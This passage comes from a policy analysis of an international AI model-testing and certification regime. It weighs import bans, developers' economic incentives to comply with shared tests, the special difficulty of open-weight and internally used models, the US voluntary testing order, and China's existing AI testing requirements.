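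The import ban would be hard to enforce because an inspector can see whether a pallet has a mark, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. A narrower ban on AI services and on devices that contain a model would be practical, but it would put less pressure on countries that export mostly other goods. The ban might also break WTO rules against treating similar products differently because of their origin, unless an exception applied.

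Poorer countries could lose certification simply because they had no one to write or enforce the rules. Exempting countries where nobody trains large models would solve most of this problem, although the organisation would have to make sure that developers did not move there. The organisation would also need cooperation from Taiwan, one of the main chip suppliers. If it admitted only UN members, it would be asking Taiwan to enforce rules that Taiwan had no part in writing.

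Power is the most serious difficulty. If a few middle-sized countries refused everything made with American AI, they would hurt themselves far more than the United States. The United States and China could also certify their own partners and exclude each other's. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the American supply-chain group Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization might encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Certification would probably work best on countries that want to trade with both sides and have no leading developer to protect.

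### When testing pays for a developer

An ordinary market requirement could still influence a developer whose home country stayed out. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion might have to spend $20 million a year on a shared test to keep selling in states that supply 5% of its sales, or $500 million. The $20 million is better compared with the profit the developer would lose by leaving those states than with the $500 million in sales, because leaving would also save the cost of serving those customers.

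If *R* is total revenue, *s* the adopting states' share of it, *m* the profit on each dollar of sales and *C* the cost of testing, the developer gains from complying when:

*s* × *R* × *m* > *C*

The share at which it would be indifferent is *C* ÷ (*R* × *m*).

| Profit on each dollar of sales | Profit from the adopting states | Share below which the developer would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cents (counting revenue alone) | $500 million | 0.2% |
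| 40 cents | $200 million | 0.5% |
| 10 cents | $50 million | 2% |

At 5% of sales, the developer complies in every row. States also gain from using the same test. If the developer makes a profit of 40 cents on the dollar, a country that supplies 0.1% of its sales is worth $4 million a year, so the developer would leave rather than spend $20 million on that country's own test. Six such countries with a common test would be worth $24 million a year, and the developer would stay. If each of the six required its own $20 million test, the developer would leave them all.

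At the same profit rate and the same 5% share, a developer with revenue below $1 billion would lose money by complying. A standard would need a cheaper version for small companies, or it might drive them out of the market and leave it to the largest ones.

A bad result could cost a developer much more than the test itself. Suppose a finding that its model was dangerous would lose the developer $500 million of sales elsewhere, worth $200 million in profit. The developer would still take the test unless it thought the chance of such a finding was above 90%. With $1 billion of sales at stake, that threshold would fall to 45%. The developers with the most reason to leave would therefore be those that already suspected their model was dangerous, and regulators would most want to test them.

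### Models that nobody has to buy

The calculation fails for a model that anyone can download for free, because its developer may earn nothing from an adopting state and so have nothing to lose there. The state can still require hospitals, banks and hosting companies to use only tested models, but a criminal can download an untested one from a website abroad.

An institute can test a model without permission once anyone can download it. Members would therefore get reliable information about open models from countries outside the body, though too late to stop their release. If closed models reached a dangerous ability first, testing them would give governments some warning before an open model caught up.

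It is uncertain how much warning the lag between closed and open models gives. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different measures, so comparing them does not show how quickly the gap narrowed, and both predate the models of 2026. A year would give companies time to repair weaknesses that a closed model had found. Three months would be shorter than the five and a half months that even a fast international body might need to approve new test tasks.

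Commercial pressure may make foreign test requirements matter again to some of these developers. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed Chinese developers moving from full openness towards a mix of open and staged releases. A company that keeps its best model for paying customers could lose foreign sales if it doesn't meet the test requirements.

A model that a developer uses only inside the company has no foreign sales, so *s* in the formula is zero. Testing it for foreign regulators costs $20 million and earns nothing, whether one importing state demands the test or 190 do. Apart from the developer itself, only the government of a country where the company works, or one that controls something the company needs, such as chips, has much power to require the test.

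### Many importers or one host

If the main host of frontier developers joined the body but a hundred importing countries did not, the host could require companies to test models before using them internally, and customers in the absent countries would still receive tested models. If the hundred importers joined but the host did not, they could demand tests of models on sale to them, but not of unreleased ones. The host could even tell its developers not to cooperate, as the American government briefly did over British testing.

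For the most dangerous abilities, the absence of one host therefore matters more than the absence of many importers. The importers' absence would still be a loss, because they can supply graders in their own languages and the prospect of selling to them makes developers comply.

The United States has the means to test frontier models but has chosen not to require testing. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval, and a classified process determines which models it covers. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI,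 Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear how these agreements will fit with the order.

Those agreements are a plausible way to apply a common test to American developers without a treaty. The American institute belongs to the Network and could run a shared procedure on unreleased models now if the companies and the administration agreed. But a company could withdraw, and the government could keep the results secret, in which case other countries would gain little from the testing.

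Importing countries are also in a weaker position than the calculation suggests. In the Brookings discussion, speakers said that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models after the government held back Anthropic's Fable 5. A country afraid of losing access cannot easily threaten to refuse a model. Some companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or hard to obtain. That gives buyers more choice, but a test applied only to American models would send some customers to untested Chinese ones.

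### What China already tests

China requires tests of its own. Under a 2024 document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, companies offering generative AI to the public must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. ISO's draft on testing generative AI leaves out such numbers. With 1,000 independent questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is just under one percentage point.

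Most of the risks on TC260's list concern content, including politics, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A chatbot could pass the test and still be very good at cyberattacks. The requirement shows that China can make companies follow a detailed test procedure, but not that its officials would accept a foreign one or use it to test for the same dangers.

Chinese researchers have also tested for the dangers that worry the Network's members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published results on seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. It set a "yellow line" as a warning and a higher "red line" for unacceptable danger. No model it tested crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Because the laboratory also develops models, it has an interest in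 the results, and an outside institute would need to repeat the tests before relying on them.

*The novelty exposed* found that few reports on open-weight models include any third-party evaluation, which makes Chinese developers' own practice harder to judge from outside. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which participants disagreed about Chinese policy. Some thought officials would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change officials' minds.

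China therefore has institutes that could run a shared test and a government that could require it. Recognition of test results may be more realistic than membership in the Network. The Network and a Chinese institute could start by testing an open-weight model on harmless public tasks, publish both sets of scores, and move to more sensitive tests only if the results agreed. China's absence matters most for open models, because its developers release so many of them, while the absence of the United States matters most for closed and unreleased ones.

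### Whether the standard would still work

In its modest form, the fourth premise is that members can get reliable results from the models they test. This requires sound methods and access to the models, but it does not require every important state to join. Members can download and test an open model from any country, and they can require access to a closed one as a condition of sale. Such tests would help buyers and give regulators a common measure even if neither the United States nor China joined.

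The ambitious goal is for states outside the body to apply its standard anyway. Taiwan shows that this can happen when a government wants trade and the standard deals with a technical method. For AI, it is plausible for models that companies sell widely, if the adopting states share one test and the host government does not obstruct it. For models that stay inside a company, and for open models before their release, it is plausible only if the host governments act themselves. They could do so without joining the body, by having their own institutes run its test at home and share enough of the results for other governments to check them.
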